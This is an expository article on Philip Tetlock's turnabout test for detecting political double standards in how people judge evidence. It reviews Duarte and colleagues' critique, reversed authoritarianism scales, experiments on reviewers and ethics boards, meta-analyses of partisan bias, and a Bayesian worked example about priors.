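# Tetlock's turnabout test: reversing the politics of a claim to detect double standards

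## How the test works and where it comes from

The turnabout test is a thought experiment for finding political double standards in how people judge evidence. Someone who has accepted or rejected a claim imagines that the same evidence, gathered by the same methods, had supported the opposite political conclusion, and asks whether the verdict would stay the same. Psychologists credit the idea to Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, who is best known for his research on forecasting but has also written for decades about how politics distorts research. They have mostly used the test on their own field, where liberals far outnumber conservatives.

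Suppose economists study forty towns and find that a higher minimum wage did not reduce employment. A reader who favours higher minimum wages accepts the result without question. Now suppose the economists had used the same methods in the same towns and found that it did reduce employment. If the reader would then want to know how the economists chose the towns and whether forty were enough, those questions were also worth asking about the first result.

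Spelled out, the test has five steps:

1. State the claim, and separately the evidence for it.
2. Build the mirror case, a counterpart with the same evidence and methods but the opposite political valence (the side that a finding favours).
3. Judge the mirror case on its own.
4. Compare the two verdicts.
5. If they differ, either name a relevant difference between the cases or revise one of the verdicts.

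The last step takes the most effort. A double standard means judging similar cases more or less strictly when there is no relevant difference between them, so a reader who can point to such a difference hasn't applied one. Otherwise, the reader still has to decide which verdict to change. Perhaps forty towns were too few all along, or perhaps they were enough and the second reaction was nitpicking.

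The wage example reverses a study's conclusion while keeping its method the same. The test can also reverse the source, keeping the claim the same but changing who makes it. For example, a reader who hears from a trade union that the forty towns lost no jobs imagines hearing the same report from an employers' federation. It helps to distinguish the two reversals because they allow different excuses for unequal treatment. A federation that publishes a finding against its own interest may well deserve more trust than a union that publishes a convenient one, but that doesn't justify treating forty towns as enough for one result and too few for the other.

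The turnabout test also differs from the reversal test of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, which targets status quo bias. Their test is to ask people who oppose a change in one direction whether they would oppose a change in the other too and, if so, why the present level should be the best one.

### Tetlock's "scientific hell"

Tetlock set out the reasoning behind the test in a 1994 article, *Political psychology or politicized psychology?*, which the climate scientist Curry excerpted at length in *Is the road to scientific hell paved with good moral intentions?* (2014). Tetlock started from the premise that nobody can do political psychology without values. Researchers care about their causes, and this affects how they define concepts and design studies. When reviewers, editors and funders care about the same causes, they are less likely to catch the resulting mistakes. The eventual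 result is what Tetlock called scientific hell, where researchers persuade only the people who already agreed with them and outsiders see them as one more group of partisans.

Tetlock called value neutrality "an impossible ideal" that still serves as "a useful benchmark". The turnabout test gives researchers a way to use that benchmark. They cannot check whether a judgment is free of values, but they can check whether two similar cases got the same treatment.

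Tetlock expected the worst trouble where evidence about causes is weak and the policy stakes are high, and both of the article's main targets fit that description. One was the psychologist Ralph White's work on nuclear deterrence. Whether nuclear threats kept the peace or endangered it depends on what would have happened without them, which nobody can test. The other was David Sears and Donald Kinder's theory of symbolic racism, which Tetlock and the political scientist Paul Sniderman had already criticised in 1986. According to the theory, American racism survived the 1960s by changing into a moral feeling that Black Americans violate traditional values such as individualism and the work ethic. An obvious objection is that people can look racist on a measure based on the theory merely because they hold conservative views about individual effort.

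Tetlock conceded that the argument does not bind a scholar who puts social change ahead of the independence of science, and who could read the same article and choose activism. He thought that scholars who want to be believed by people outside their own camp need more than good intentions, and he asked for procedures that hold popular and unpopular hypotheses to the same standard. Tetlock later used the reversal in the laboratory as well. *Detecting and Punishing Unconscious Bias* (Tetlock, Mitchell and Anastasopoulos, 2013) found that liberals supported using a technology to detect unconscious racism but not unconscious anti-Americanism, while conservatives showed the opposite pattern.

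### Embedded values and the "denial" questionnaire

In 2015 Tetlock joined Duarte, Crawford and three others in a much broader complaint about the field, *Political diversity will improve social psychological science*. They cited surveys in which 84 per cent of American psychology professors called themselves liberal and 8 per cent conservative, and argued that liberal assumptions enter the methods of such a lopsided field unnoticed. They recommended "turnabout tests" as a simple way to spot those assumptions and credited the test to Tetlock's 1994 article, although the word "turnabout" does not appear in that article's abstract or in the passages Curry reprinted.

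Duarte and colleagues first apply the test to embedded values, which are political values that researchers build into a study's questions or measures and then treat as facts, so that anyone who disagrees appears to be mistaken. Their main example is a 2010 study by Irina Feygina, John Jost and Rachel Goldsmith on the "denial of environmental realities". The study measured four kinds of denial, and Duarte and colleagues go through a sample item for each.

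The first was denial that an ecological crisis is possible. Respondents counted as deniers if they disagreed that, on the present course, "we will soon experience a major environmental catastrophe". But someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible will also disagree if they expect it in two hundred years or put its chance at one in three. The item also doesn't define "soon" or "major", so there is no definite fact to deny.

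Respondents were next counted as denying limits to growth for agreeing that the Earth has "plenty of natural resources" if people learn how to develop them. But plentiful resources can still be limited, and Duarte and colleagues suggest that an item calling the Earth's resources infinite would have measured this denial. They add that scholars dispute whether such limits to growth are a reality, and that the economist Julian Simon won a famous wager against the biologist Paul Ehrlich by betting on plentiful resources.

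The item measuring denial of the need to respect nature's constraints was a prediction that humans will eventually understand nature well enough to control it. A prediction about the distant future cannot yet be a fact, and "we should abide by nature's constraints" is moral advice. The paper then reverses the case, arguing that a researcher could with equal justification diagnose everyone who rejects the prediction with denial of human creativity and intelligence.

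The last item, on the danger of upsetting nature's balance, described that balance as "strong enough to cope with the impacts of modern industrial nations". The objection is again that the item is vague. People can agree or disagree with it, and the difference between them may be psychologically interesting, but disagreeing about a claim this vague is not denial.

To make the pattern visible, Duarte and colleagues imagine a conservative field of psychology whose journals regularly publish studies of "the denial of the benefits of free market capitalism", a strong military or church attendance. They also reverse the politics of a study of unethical decisions. The choices it classed as unethical included not formally siding with a female colleague's harassment complaint, despite having little information about it, and putting a company's welfare ahead of avoiding unspecified environmental harm.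 Conservative psychologists could just as easily define ethics by respect for authority and private property, and find that liberals are unethical.

A defender of the denial study could answer at step five that the two claims shouldn't be treated alike, because the evidence for environmental damage is far better than the evidence for the benefits of church attendance. That difference would be relevant if the items had drawn on that evidence, but respondents rated statements that used words like "plenty" and "soon", or that predicted the eventual mastery of nature. Duarte and colleagues accept that real denial exists and propose testing for it by showing people time-lapse footage of the sea rising over an island and asking whether the sea is rising. Their complaint also doesn't undermine the study's correlations, and the items may measure environmental attitudes well. The mistake was to label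 those attitudes denial, and the study's conclusion depended on that label.

Duarte and colleagues next apply the test to psychologists' explanations of why their field has so few conservatives. One popular explanation is self-selection, meaning that conservatives prefer other careers, and much of the support for it comes from interviews and surveys of academics. Yet many behavioural scientists reject the same explanation when an engineering department uses it to account for a shortage of women. They reply that self-reports miss unconscious prejudice and that organisations put up barriers their own managers fail to see. Duarte and colleagues call this a failure of the turnabout test that outsiders will find "particularly galling". They grant that self-selection explains some of the imbalance, and there is decent evidence that it does, since liberal students enter college more interested in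 doctorates. Their objection is to the inconsistent standard of proof, not to the explanation itself. The same objection applies to a conservative who dismisses hidden bias in engineering but sees it throughout psychology departments.

The third use is as advice to reviewers of politically charged manuscripts and grant proposals. They should ask themselves and their colleagues how they would react if researchers used the same standards of proof to argue for "the mirror-image ideological conclusion". The authors had in mind experiments in which reviewers and ethics boards treated otherwise identical studies differently according to their politics. They also called for adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together.

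### An authoritarianism scale with the politics reversed

In one case, researchers actually built a politically reversed measure instead of only imagining a conservative psychology, which critics can always say proves nothing. The most widely used measure of authoritarianism is the psychologist Bob Altemeyer's questionnaire, which has items describing strong leaders who defend tradition and religion against troublemakers. People who score high on it tend to be conservative. Altemeyer also looked for authoritarians on the left and reported that they were extremely rare.

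In *Finding the Loch Ness Monster*, Conway, Houck and colleagues (2017) kept the questionnaire's authoritarian wording but replaced the authorities with ones liberals might like. An item about trusting "the proper authorities in government and religion" over "noisy rabble-rousers" became one about trusting the proper authorities in science on subjects like global warming and evolution. Another new item calls for "a mighty and liberal leader" to destroy traditional ways. The researchers gave one version or the other to 475 students at the University of Montana, and then to 298 Americans recruited online.

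| Correlation | Students | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original scale with conservatism | .50 | .68 |
| Rewritten scale with liberalism | .59 | .56 |

The difference between the two correlations was not statistically significant in either sample. When Conway and colleagues compared average scores, liberals answering the left-wing version scored highest in both samples. But no group of students averaged above 4 on the scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, so the typical liberal student was not calling for a mighty leader.

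One objection is that liberals were simply agreeing with liberal content. For example, one item reads "Progressive ways and liberal values show the best way of life", which even a mild liberal could endorse. Conway and colleagues respond by applying the turnabout test without naming it, citing Tetlock's 1994 article. They argue that if this objection invalidates the new scale, it also invalidates the old one, because conservatives may simply have been agreeing with conservative content. This reply seems right for the items about values but is weaker for the item about scientists. Deferring to biologists about evolution can be a sensible judgment about who knows the subject, while deferring to government and religion in general is harder to defend that way, so the reversal is not quite exact.

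The results were not entirely symmetrical. Four items on a companion dogmatism questionnaire mentioned no political topic. Among the students, scores on those four items correlated strongly with scores on the original authoritarianism scale (.56) but hardly at all with scores on the rewritten one (.02). The gap narrowed in the online sample but remained (.69 against .21). Perhaps left-wing authoritarians are less dogmatic in general, or perhaps the supposedly neutral items lean conservative; Conway and colleagues say their data cannot settle it. The reversal does show that nobody should use the old scale alone to prove that conservatives are more authoritarian, but it does not establish that the two sides are equally so. *Clarifying the structure and nature of left-wing authoritarianism* (2021) introduces a new measure of the left-wing kind, developed across six samples totalling 7,258 people,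 that relies less on the wording of a right-wing original.

### How other psychologists responded

The journal printed commentaries alongside the article by Duarte and colleagues, and several commentators welcomed the test. David Funder, a personality psychologist, called it particularly promising and wanted researchers to use it routinely on any finding, political or not. Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams wrote two versions of an invented study for reviewers to rate. In one, allowing for parents' education and income removes about 90 per cent of the average IQ gap between Black and white Americans; in the other, it removes only 30 per cent. The design and data source are identical, so reviewers should rate the method the same in both versions. Ceci and Williams also wondered whether a journal would be as willing to publish proof that reviewers are biased as proof that they are not.

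Scott Lilienfeld used a subtler reversal that changed only how a finding was described. Researchers had written that conservatives have an enlarged right amygdala, a brain region involved in processing threats, and may therefore be more sensitive to danger. Lilienfeld pointed out that they could as well have written that liberals have a reduced one and may be less sensitive to danger, which would describe the same finding but make liberals seem to be the group that needs explaining.

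Evan Charney applied the test to the authors themselves. They had attributed part of the shortage of conservatives to liberals' higher scores on "openness to experience", a standard personality trait. Charney found that people lose points on a leading questionnaire for this trait if they look to religious authorities on moral questions. The authors had complained about embedded values of this kind but missed this one. It is in one of the trait's six components, so it may account for only part of the link with liberalism.

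Most of the criticism was about parts of the article other than the turnabout test. Alice Eagly thought it had stigmatised a whole field on the strength of a few studies that other psychologists soon corrected. Andrew Gelman and Neil Gross saw no good evidence that politically mixed fields produce better research. Sears, whom Tetlock had criticised in 1994, wrote with Kevin Binning that political uniformity does harm the field's intellectual life, though they considered racial and ethnic diversity more urgent. Peter Ditto and colleagues came closest to objecting to the test itself, fearing that psychologists might replace a liberal bias with an "equivalency bias", a presumption that left and right must be equally flawed. Anyone who builds mirror cases runs that risk, because the method starts by assuming a symmetry between left and right that may not exist. Tetlock and his co-authors replied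 that commentators had largely accepted that the field is politically uniform and that this sometimes harms its science, and that most of the disagreement was over whether more diversity would help.

Roy Baumeister, who had decided decades earlier to stop defending a viewpoint and had even given up voting, gave the most personal account, describing a set of private tests for liberal bias. In one, a proper mirror case, Baumeister asks whether one objects when police single out Black people for suspicion but not when they single out men. Others are closer to reminders, such as asking whether one sees the harm corporations do but overlooks the good. Baumeister admitted having no way to prove that any of this reduces bias. Baumeister also warned that people can never tell by introspection whether they are biased, yet someone running the turnabout test alone has only introspection to predict how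 they would have reacted to the mirror case.

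## Experiments that keep the evidence and reverse its politics

Researchers can run the thought experiment as a real one by writing both versions of a study and giving each person one at random. In the minimum wage example, half the readers would get a report that forty towns lost no jobs, and the other half would get the same report with the finding reversed. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in everything else. If their ratings of the economists' methods differ by more than chance would produce, the reversed finding caused the difference.

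The researchers also have to look at each political side separately. Suppose supporters of a higher minimum wage rate the study 6 when it finds no job losses and 4 when it finds some, and an equal number of opponents do the opposite. Both versions then average 5, which hides the double standard on each side. Even then, separating the sides can only show a double standard in a group, not in an individual, because each person rates only one version.

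*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 of these experiments, with over 18,000 participants, to compare liberals with conservatives. Fewer experiments have tested people who judge research or politics for a living, which is closer to what worried Duarte and colleagues.

### Reviewers and ethics boards

Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz (1975) sent psychologists a short report comparing the psychological well-being of student political activists with that of other students. The two versions differed only in the results and discussion, where the researchers swapped every mention of activists and non-activists. Some reviewers were more liberal than others, and some specialised in the topic. They all thought they were trying out a new rating form, so they had little reason to worry about looking biased.

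The reviewers' politics sometimes affected whether they thought the report deserved publication, but made little difference to how they scored it on specific criteria of scientific quality. So they apparently did not convince themselves that the unwelcome version had worse methods. The bias appeared in the overall verdict, where a reviewer has the most discretion. A reviewer could partly defend this by arguing that surprising results are more worth publishing, since what surprises people depends on what they already believe. Surprise would be relevant to the decision to publish, though not to judging the methods.

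Reviewers can also rate a paper's methods lower because of its results, even when politics isn't involved. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 journal reviewers to referee manuscripts that described the same procedures but reported different results. When the results contradicted the dominant view in their field, more reviewers rejected the paper and they rated its methodology lower. So if reversing a paper's politics changes reviewers' verdicts, the cause could be loyalty to a theory that happens to favor one political side.

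Stephen Ceci, whose invented IQ study appeared among the commentaries in 2015, had tried a political reversal thirty years earlier. With Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin, he sent about 150 university ethics boards a proposal for a study of either ordinary discrimination or "reverse discrimination" (discrimination against members of the majority). The boards approved the reverse discrimination version less often. This is harder to defend than the journal reviewers' behaviour, because an ethics board's main job is to protect the people who take part in a study, and they would have gone through the same procedure in both cases. A board that objected because of how the public might use the findings would have been judging the politics of the conclusion.

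### Looking for bias in real studies

Two later projects looked for political bias in real psychology research. One was a 2018 study by Orly Eitan and colleagues. *Datasets from a research project examining the role of politics* (Viganola, Eitan and colleagues, 2018) describes its data in detail. Eitan's team collected 846 abstracts with political keywords from ten years of social psychology's main conference. Online raters identified 306 as actually about politics, and another 2,560 raters then judged how each of these treated liberals and conservatives.

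The abstracts offered explanations of conservatives more often than of liberals, and they described conservatives more negatively. The gaps were 0.21 and 0.33 standard deviations, which are usually considered small. Conservative raters were, if anything, less likely than liberal raters to notice these gaps, so conservatives taking offence doesn't explain them. The team also asked 198 people, nearly all of them academics, to predict the results. They predicted both directions correctly but overestimated the gaps, at 0.41 and 0.45, and moderated their views of the field's bias after learning the true figures.

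None of this involves a mirror case, so it cannot separate a biased description from an accurate one. If conservatives do score worse on something, a fair abstract will say so. The project's test of journals has a similar problem. It compared different studies with different methods, so it might miss a journal's leniency towards weak studies with congenial findings. Abstracts that focused on conservatives or cast them in a bad light were no more likely to be published, but Viganola and colleagues could establish what had happened to only 137 of the 306, of which 64 were published.

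In the other project, Diego Reinero and colleagues (2020) reasoned that if the field had lower standards for left-leaning findings, those findings should fail more often when other researchers repeated the studies. They examined 194 replication attempts and found no such difference. Honeycutt and Jussim (2023), in *Political Bias in the Social Sciences*, object that almost none of the 194 studies were political. Working back from the published percentages, they estimate that at most 24 leaned either way, 20 to the left and 4 to the right. One of the supposedly liberal findings was that reading literary fiction helps people understand other minds.

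Lee Jussim, one of Duarte's co-authors, turned down an invitation from another, Jarret Crawford, to join an early version of the replication project. Honeycutt and Jussim nevertheless think its conclusion is probably true, because so many other things affect whether a study replicates. But they go too far in suggesting that the publication of such a flawed paper in a prestigious journal is itself plausible evidence of political bias. Testing for that bias would require sending the journal an equally flawed paper that found left-leaning studies less replicable and seeing whether the editors rejected it.

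### Foreign-policy experts

In his 1999 article *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock tested specialists in foreign affairs who already disagreed about history along political lines. Liberals thought that fairly minor events could have made the Soviet Union much better, while conservatives thought the same about South Africa. Tetlock asked them how they would react if a research team announced new evidence, and randomly varied which side the evidence supported. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, Tetlock reported pervasive double standards, with experts turning on "the high-intensity search light of skepticism" only for results they disliked.

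The evidence was hypothetical, so the experts had no documents to inspect. Tetlock measured how ready they were to doubt the evidence. An expert who has read about a subject for decades may also have good reason to be more skeptical of a finding that contradicts that reading, and whether this is irrational is a separate question.

The article also describes a double standard in how experts explained their real predictions. Tetlock had collected these predictions since the 1980s, and experts who claimed to be at least 80 per cent certain were right only 45 per cent of the time. Many who were wrong said they had almost been right, arguing, for example, that the coup against Gorbachev could have saved Soviet communism. By the same reasoning, the experts who correctly predicted its collapse had almost been wrong, but they very rarely said so.

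### One technology and two targets

The experiment on unconscious bias by Tetlock and colleagues, mentioned earlier, also recorded participants' reasons and then showed them the other side of the case. The participants were 95 managers on business courses at Berkeley. They all read about a new technology that combines brain scans with reaction times to detect attitudes people don't know they have. They also read that researchers had found such attitudes to be widespread and that the scores predicted behaviour.

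For 33 of the managers, the attitude was prejudice against African Americans. For another 32, it was anti-Americanism among American Muslims, which employers might want to detect in people with sensitive jobs. The remaining 30, a control group, did not read about any particular use. The managers then answered questions on scales from 1 to 9, where 5 usually meant "somewhat agree".

On average, the three groups gave nearly identical answers. When asked whether society should use the technology to prevent harmful decisions, they averaged 4.88 for racism, 4.97 for anti-Americanism and 4.80 in the control group. The double standard appeared only once the researchers divided the managers into thirds by their politics and combined several answers into a measure of support:

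| Average support for the technology | Detecting racism | Detecting anti-Americanism |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 5.75 | 4.14 |
| Moderates | 4.90 | 4.91 |
| Conservatives | 4.23 | 5.90 |

Dividing 95 people by condition and politics leaves very few in each group. The statistical tests imply that the liberal and conservative averages for racism came from 18 people in total and those for anti-Americanism from 21, or about ten people per average. Even with groups this small, gaps of this size would rarely occur by chance, but a larger experiment could easily find them to be half or twice as big.

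The mirror case also differs from the original in more than its politics. The technology for detecting racism screens managers from the majority to protect employees' careers, while the one for detecting anti-Americanism screens Muslims to prevent security lapses. The question about fining companies that refuse to use the technology mentions damaged careers in the racism version and an accidental death in the anti-Americanism version. A liberal might object to singling out a religious minority, and a conservative might think that preventing deaths justifies more intrusion. Both would be responding to relevant differences, so the gaps in support do not prove a double standard.

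The managers' objections depended on their politics and the technology's target, even though the scientists and their methods were the same in both versions. When the target was racism, conservatives were more likely to doubt that the attitude was widespread and to see a serious potential for misuse. When it was anti-Americanism, liberals doubted that the attitude was widespread, saw less scientific value in the technology and suspected the scientists of having a political agenda.

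Tetlock and colleagues also asked which mistake is worse, wrongly labelling someone as biased or failing to spot someone who is. If people answered from a general principle, their politics should have predicted their answer equally well whatever the technology was for, but it did not. The correlation between conservatism and worrying more about missed cases was a weak .18 in the control group and −.15 for anti-Americanism, but −.55 for racism. Further analysis traced the change mainly to liberals, who minded false accusations less when the accusation was racism. The article's closing discussion says that conservatives worried about biased researchers and liberals about the costs of errors, but its regressions indicate the opposite. For step five of the turnabout test, a principle someone cites to justify treating two cases differently is therefore a good defence only if they also apply it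 elsewhere.

### When people see both versions

After giving their opinions, the managers learned of the other use and said whether it would change their support. Those who had first considered racism were asked about anti-Americanism, and vice versa. Liberals and conservatives no longer differed significantly. Both averaged 4.83 when the use switched to anti-Americanism, and they averaged 4.44 and 4.80, respectively, when it switched to racism.

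Liberals and conservatives may still have disagreed, because the new question measured a change in support, with 5 meaning the same support as before. Taken literally, a liberal who disliked the technology for detecting anti-Americanism and then answered 5 was saying that they would dislike it just as much for detecting racism. A liberal who had started with racism and answered 5 was saying that they would support both uses. But neither group was still willing to admit to treating the two cases differently. Managers from the control group, who had not yet committed themselves to a political use, still split along the usual lines when they heard about the use for detecting racism, with liberals at 5.7 and conservatives at 4.08.

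Tetlock and colleagues think people wanted to be consistent with their first answer, so rejecting the technology for a use they disliked made them less willing to accept it for a use they would otherwise have liked. This is a good reason to show each person only one version in an experiment. It is also a problem for people who try the turnabout test on themselves, because they necessarily know about both cases and can make their answers match without judging either fairly.

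The managers also looked back and rated whether they had been too eager to embrace the technology (below 5) or too quick to reject it (above 5). Those at the political extremes regretted their enthusiasm more. They averaged 4.46 after the racism version and 3.75 after the anti-Americanism one, while everyone else stayed close to 4.9. Tetlock and colleagues warn that this could be regression toward the mean, so it may not show that the test works best on the people who need it most. Extreme answers are partly accidental, so people who give them tend to land closer to the average when they answer again, even if they have learned nothing. Moderates are already near the average, so this effect would barely move them. The groups were again very small, with 12 or 13 people from the extremes in each condition.

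### Asking the question of oneself

Most people do not think they need the test. *Bias in bias recognition* reports that people see others, but not themselves, as biased by their existing beliefs. Telling someone to be fair is therefore rather useless, because they will usually think they already are.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible with a more specific instruction to consider the opposite. They ran two experiments with 150 participants in all. One tested how people take in new evidence on a social issue, using studies of the death penalty, and the other tested how people check their impressions of someone's personality. In the death penalty experiment, the specific instruction was very nearly the turnabout test, because it told people to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated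 a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair. Materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice also worked better than that instruction.

It is less clear why this works. According to the review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, people who consider an opposite possibility may average it with their first view, or they may become less certain and move to the middle of the scale. Either would make a partisan's ratings look less biased. But someone who averages the two verdicts never works out which was wrong, and will also lower the rating of a study that deserved a high one.

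The technique had mixed results in a more recent experiment on business decisions, *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*. People who had seen a supplier's high past score tended to rate it highly again. Asking them to consider the opposite lowered their rating of its costs from 6.21 to 5.75 and their stated chance of using it again from about 74 to 68 per cent, but did not significantly change their rating of its service. Nobody's political identity was at stake, so the effect on a committed partisan could be even smaller.

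Psychologists call the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's existing opinions "myside bias". Actively open-minded thinking is supposed to be the habit of avoiding this bias, and psychologists measure it with a questionnaire. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* reports that people who score high on the questionnaire show about as much myside bias as everyone else, although they do better on most other biases. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* found the same in two studies of how people judge true and false information, where none of 15 personal characteristics reliably predicted myside bias.

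Tetlock's foreign-policy experts are a possible exception. The 2002 book version of *Theory-Driven Reasoning* reports that overconfidence and clinging to old beliefs were worse among experts who strongly preferred simple explanations and settled answers. The findings may not conflict, because those failings are not quite the same as myside bias and the experts were judging questions on which they had built careers. Either way, open-minded readers may still need the test.

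## Whether left and right differ, and whether a changed verdict is always a bias

Liberals and conservatives both showed double standards in the experiments so far, but many political psychologists have thought conservatives more prone to them. Some of the evidence comes from Bob Altemeyer's research with his authoritarianism questionnaire, which Conway and colleagues later rewrote for the left. Altemeyer compared people's support for mandatory Christian prayer in schools with their support for mandatory Muslim prayer. High scorers on the questionnaire, mostly conservatives, supported Christian prayer more, while low scorers, mostly liberals, opposed both equally.

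Jarret Crawford, later one of Duarte's co-authors, admired this work as a liberal graduate student and set out to find more double standards among conservatives. Crawford recounts in In-Mind's *Everyone is biased* that the school-prayer result held up, but other scenarios revealed double standards on both sides, and some only on the left. Crawford's explanation was that low scorers value individual choice and object to compulsory prayer of any kind, so the school-prayer scenario can't reveal a preference between religions.

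Crawford (2012), in *The ideologically objectionable premise model*, generalised this to predict that people on either side will show favouritism, but only when they can accept the basic premise of the situation. For school prayer, Crawford replaced the mandatory prayers with a space for voluntary prayer. High scorers still preferred the Christian version, but low scorers now preferred the Muslim one.

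Giving equal verdicts doesn't show that someone is fair. A pacifist who condemns two armies' air strikes equally passes the turnabout test, but might still judge the two sides' peace offers by different standards.

### Pooling the experiments

Ditto and colleagues surveyed 951 visitors to a psychology website and found that Democrats and Republicans each thought the other party was more biased. Their meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier experiments, tested whether either party was right. It measured partisan bias, the tendency to judge otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports one's own political side.

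To qualify, an experiment needed American participants, a measure of how liberal or conservative they were, and information in two nearly identical versions, one politically welcome and one unwelcome. Participants also had to rate the information itself, such as the quality of a study's methods. Ditto and colleagues left out experiments that asked only for opinions on the issue afterwards, because different evidence can reasonably lead to different opinions. Most of the original researchers had not reported separate results for liberals and conservatives, so the team had to ask them for the data. Fifty-one experiments from 38 articles qualified.

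| | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Range for 95% of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | .245 | .208 to .280 | .003 to .486 |
| Liberals | .235 | .192 to .276 | −.038 to .508 |
| Conservatives | .255 | .205 to .304 | −.059 to .569 |

A correlation of zero would mean that people rated welcome and unwelcome information alike. In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of .245 corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation between their ratings. Reversing the source of the information had about the same effect (.251) as reversing its content (.236). Unpublished experiments found roughly half as much bias as published ones (.139 against .266), so the overall figure may be too high. The difference between left and right was not significant in either set.

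The individual experiments varied widely around the averages. In one about health care, with 1,633 participants, the correlation was .449 for conservatives and .106 for liberals. In one about gun control, it was .270 for liberals and −.248 for conservatives, who rated the unwelcome evidence more favourably than the welcome evidence. Ditto and colleagues tried to explain the variation by topic, type of participant and several other features, but found no significant pattern.

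### Whether the topics were fair

John Jost, a co-author of the environmental denial study, and Jonathan Baron, who coined the term "actively open-minded thinking", rejected the conclusion in *False Equivalence* (2019). They argued that the original researchers had chosen topics and materials for other purposes, and in ways that avoided differences between left and right. Someone who wants to demonstrate partisan bias will look for an issue that stirs up both sides, such as the death penalty, and skip one that stirs up only conservatives. If fifty researchers do this, the two sides will look equally biased in the pooled results even if conservatives are more biased across politics as a whole. Crawford's findings strengthen the objection, because making the prayer voluntary changed which side looked biased.

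Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that researchers in a mostly liberal field could just as easily have picked topics that hide liberal bias. They added that choosing an issue both sides care about doesn't guarantee equal bias, since Democrats might judge a policy by its contents while Republicans follow their party. They also doubted that anyone could draw a representative sample of political topics, because nobody could agree on the full list. They had covered abortion, immigration, taxes, global warming and a dozen other issues, and saw no practical way to do much better. This is a decent answer to the charge that researchers handpicked the issues, but it leaves open whether a different set of topics would show more bias on one side.

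Baron and Jost also thought that good habits of reasoning are more common among liberals. Ditto and colleagues read their critique as also suggesting that liberal beliefs are closer to the facts. Even if they are, that doesn't show that liberals judge evidence more fairly, because they might get their news from more accurate sources. Open-minded habits may not show it either, since they seem to do little to prevent myside bias.

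Later work has not produced agreement on whether left and right differ. *A four-level model of political polarization over science*, which draws on evidence from ten European countries, treats it as established that conservatives are more likely to question human-caused climate change, but finds no consensus on whether liberals are equally inclined to reject science that threatens their own identity. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* points out that researchers who study Americans struggle to tell whether people are defending their party or their political values, because the two go together so closely. They are easier to separate in countries with many parties, where people with similar values may vote differently.

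There may be no general answer to which side is more biased. Ditto and colleagues note that people with a strong need for security and certainty tend to be conservative in Western countries but left-wing in formerly Communist ones.

### What a prior can excuse

Baron and Jost's other objection applies to the turnabout test itself. They wrote that it is "perfectly rational to evaluate new information on the basis of prior beliefs". A person's prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing the new evidence, can justify treating identical evidence differently. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend near Berkeley who reports seeing a coyote. Coyotes live in the hills there, so the author believes her. If the same friend reported a polar bear, the author would assume she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating.

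The same reasoning applies to studies. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure of a claim, H, and hears about a new study of it. The study has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and the reader cannot tell from the description whether it is. A sound study reports the truth 90 per cent of the time, while the result of an unsound one is a coin flip.

To see what the reader should conclude, imagine 1,000 claims like H, each with one study. On the reader's own estimate, 900 of the claims are true and 100 are false. Half of the studies are sound:

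- Of the 500 sound studies, 450 are about true claims. They support the claim 405 times and contradict it 45 times.
- The other 50 sound studies are about false claims. They support the claim 5 times and contradict it 45 times.
- The 500 unsound studies support the claim 250 times and contradict it 250 times, whether or not it is true.

| | Study supports the claim | Study contradicts the claim |
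|---|---|---|
| Sound studies | 410 | 90 |
| Unsound studies | 250 | 250 |
| All studies | 660 | 340 |
| Chance that the study is sound | 410/660 = 62% | 90/340 = 26% |
| Chance that the claim is true | 630/660 = 95% | 270/340 = 79% |

Of the 630 true claims in the last row, 405 have sound studies and 225 have unsound ones; of the 270, 45 have sound studies and 225 have unsound ones. So the reader should put the chance that the study is sound at 62 per cent if it supports H and only 26 per cent if it contradicts H, although the methods are identical. Trusting the unwelcome study less is not a double standard here. But that study should still lower the reader's confidence in H from 90 to about 79 per cent, and the prior does not justify dismissing it and staying at 90.

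A reader can also use the prior twice, once to judge the study and again to update on its result. Here the reader starts at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of H. A contrary result has a 30 per cent chance of appearing if H is true and a 70 per cent chance if H is false, so the odds should fall to 9 × 30/70, or about 3.9 to 1, which leaves the reader 79 per cent sure of H. If the reader first marks the study down to a 26 per cent chance of being sound and only then updates, the two percentages become 39 and 61, the odds fall only to about 5.9 to 1, and the reader ends up 85 per cent sure.

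The error accumulates over successive studies. Suppose this reader sees one study in favour of H and then an equally good one against it. The two should cancel out and leave the reader 90 per cent sure of H, but the reader overrates the first, underrates the second and ends up 95 per cent sure. *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* (Russo, 2018) describes a common bias of this kind, in which people distort new information towards the option they currently prefer. Bayes's rule, the formula behind these calculations, requires them to assess the new information independently of the prior before combining the two.

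Ditto and colleagues made a similar point in their defence. They accepted that priors should affect how strongly people believe a claim after seeing a study, but argued that people should rate the study itself by independent criteria. That standard is too strict if the rating covers things readers cannot see, such as whether the researchers recorded their data honestly, because a surprising result is some evidence that they did not. The standard is right for anything the report states in full, since readers who know how many towns the economists studied and how they chose them learn nothing more about either from the result. The experiments are therefore most convincing when people rate specific, visible features of a study.

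The reply also reports an online survey of 401 Americans. Of those asked about someone who rates a study's methods more favourably when its results suit their politics, 98 per cent called this bias. A similar share (95 per cent) said the same of someone who rates an essay more highly because a man wrote it. The survey shows that most people accept the standard, but not that the standard is always right, and few respondents had probably considered cases like the polar bear example.

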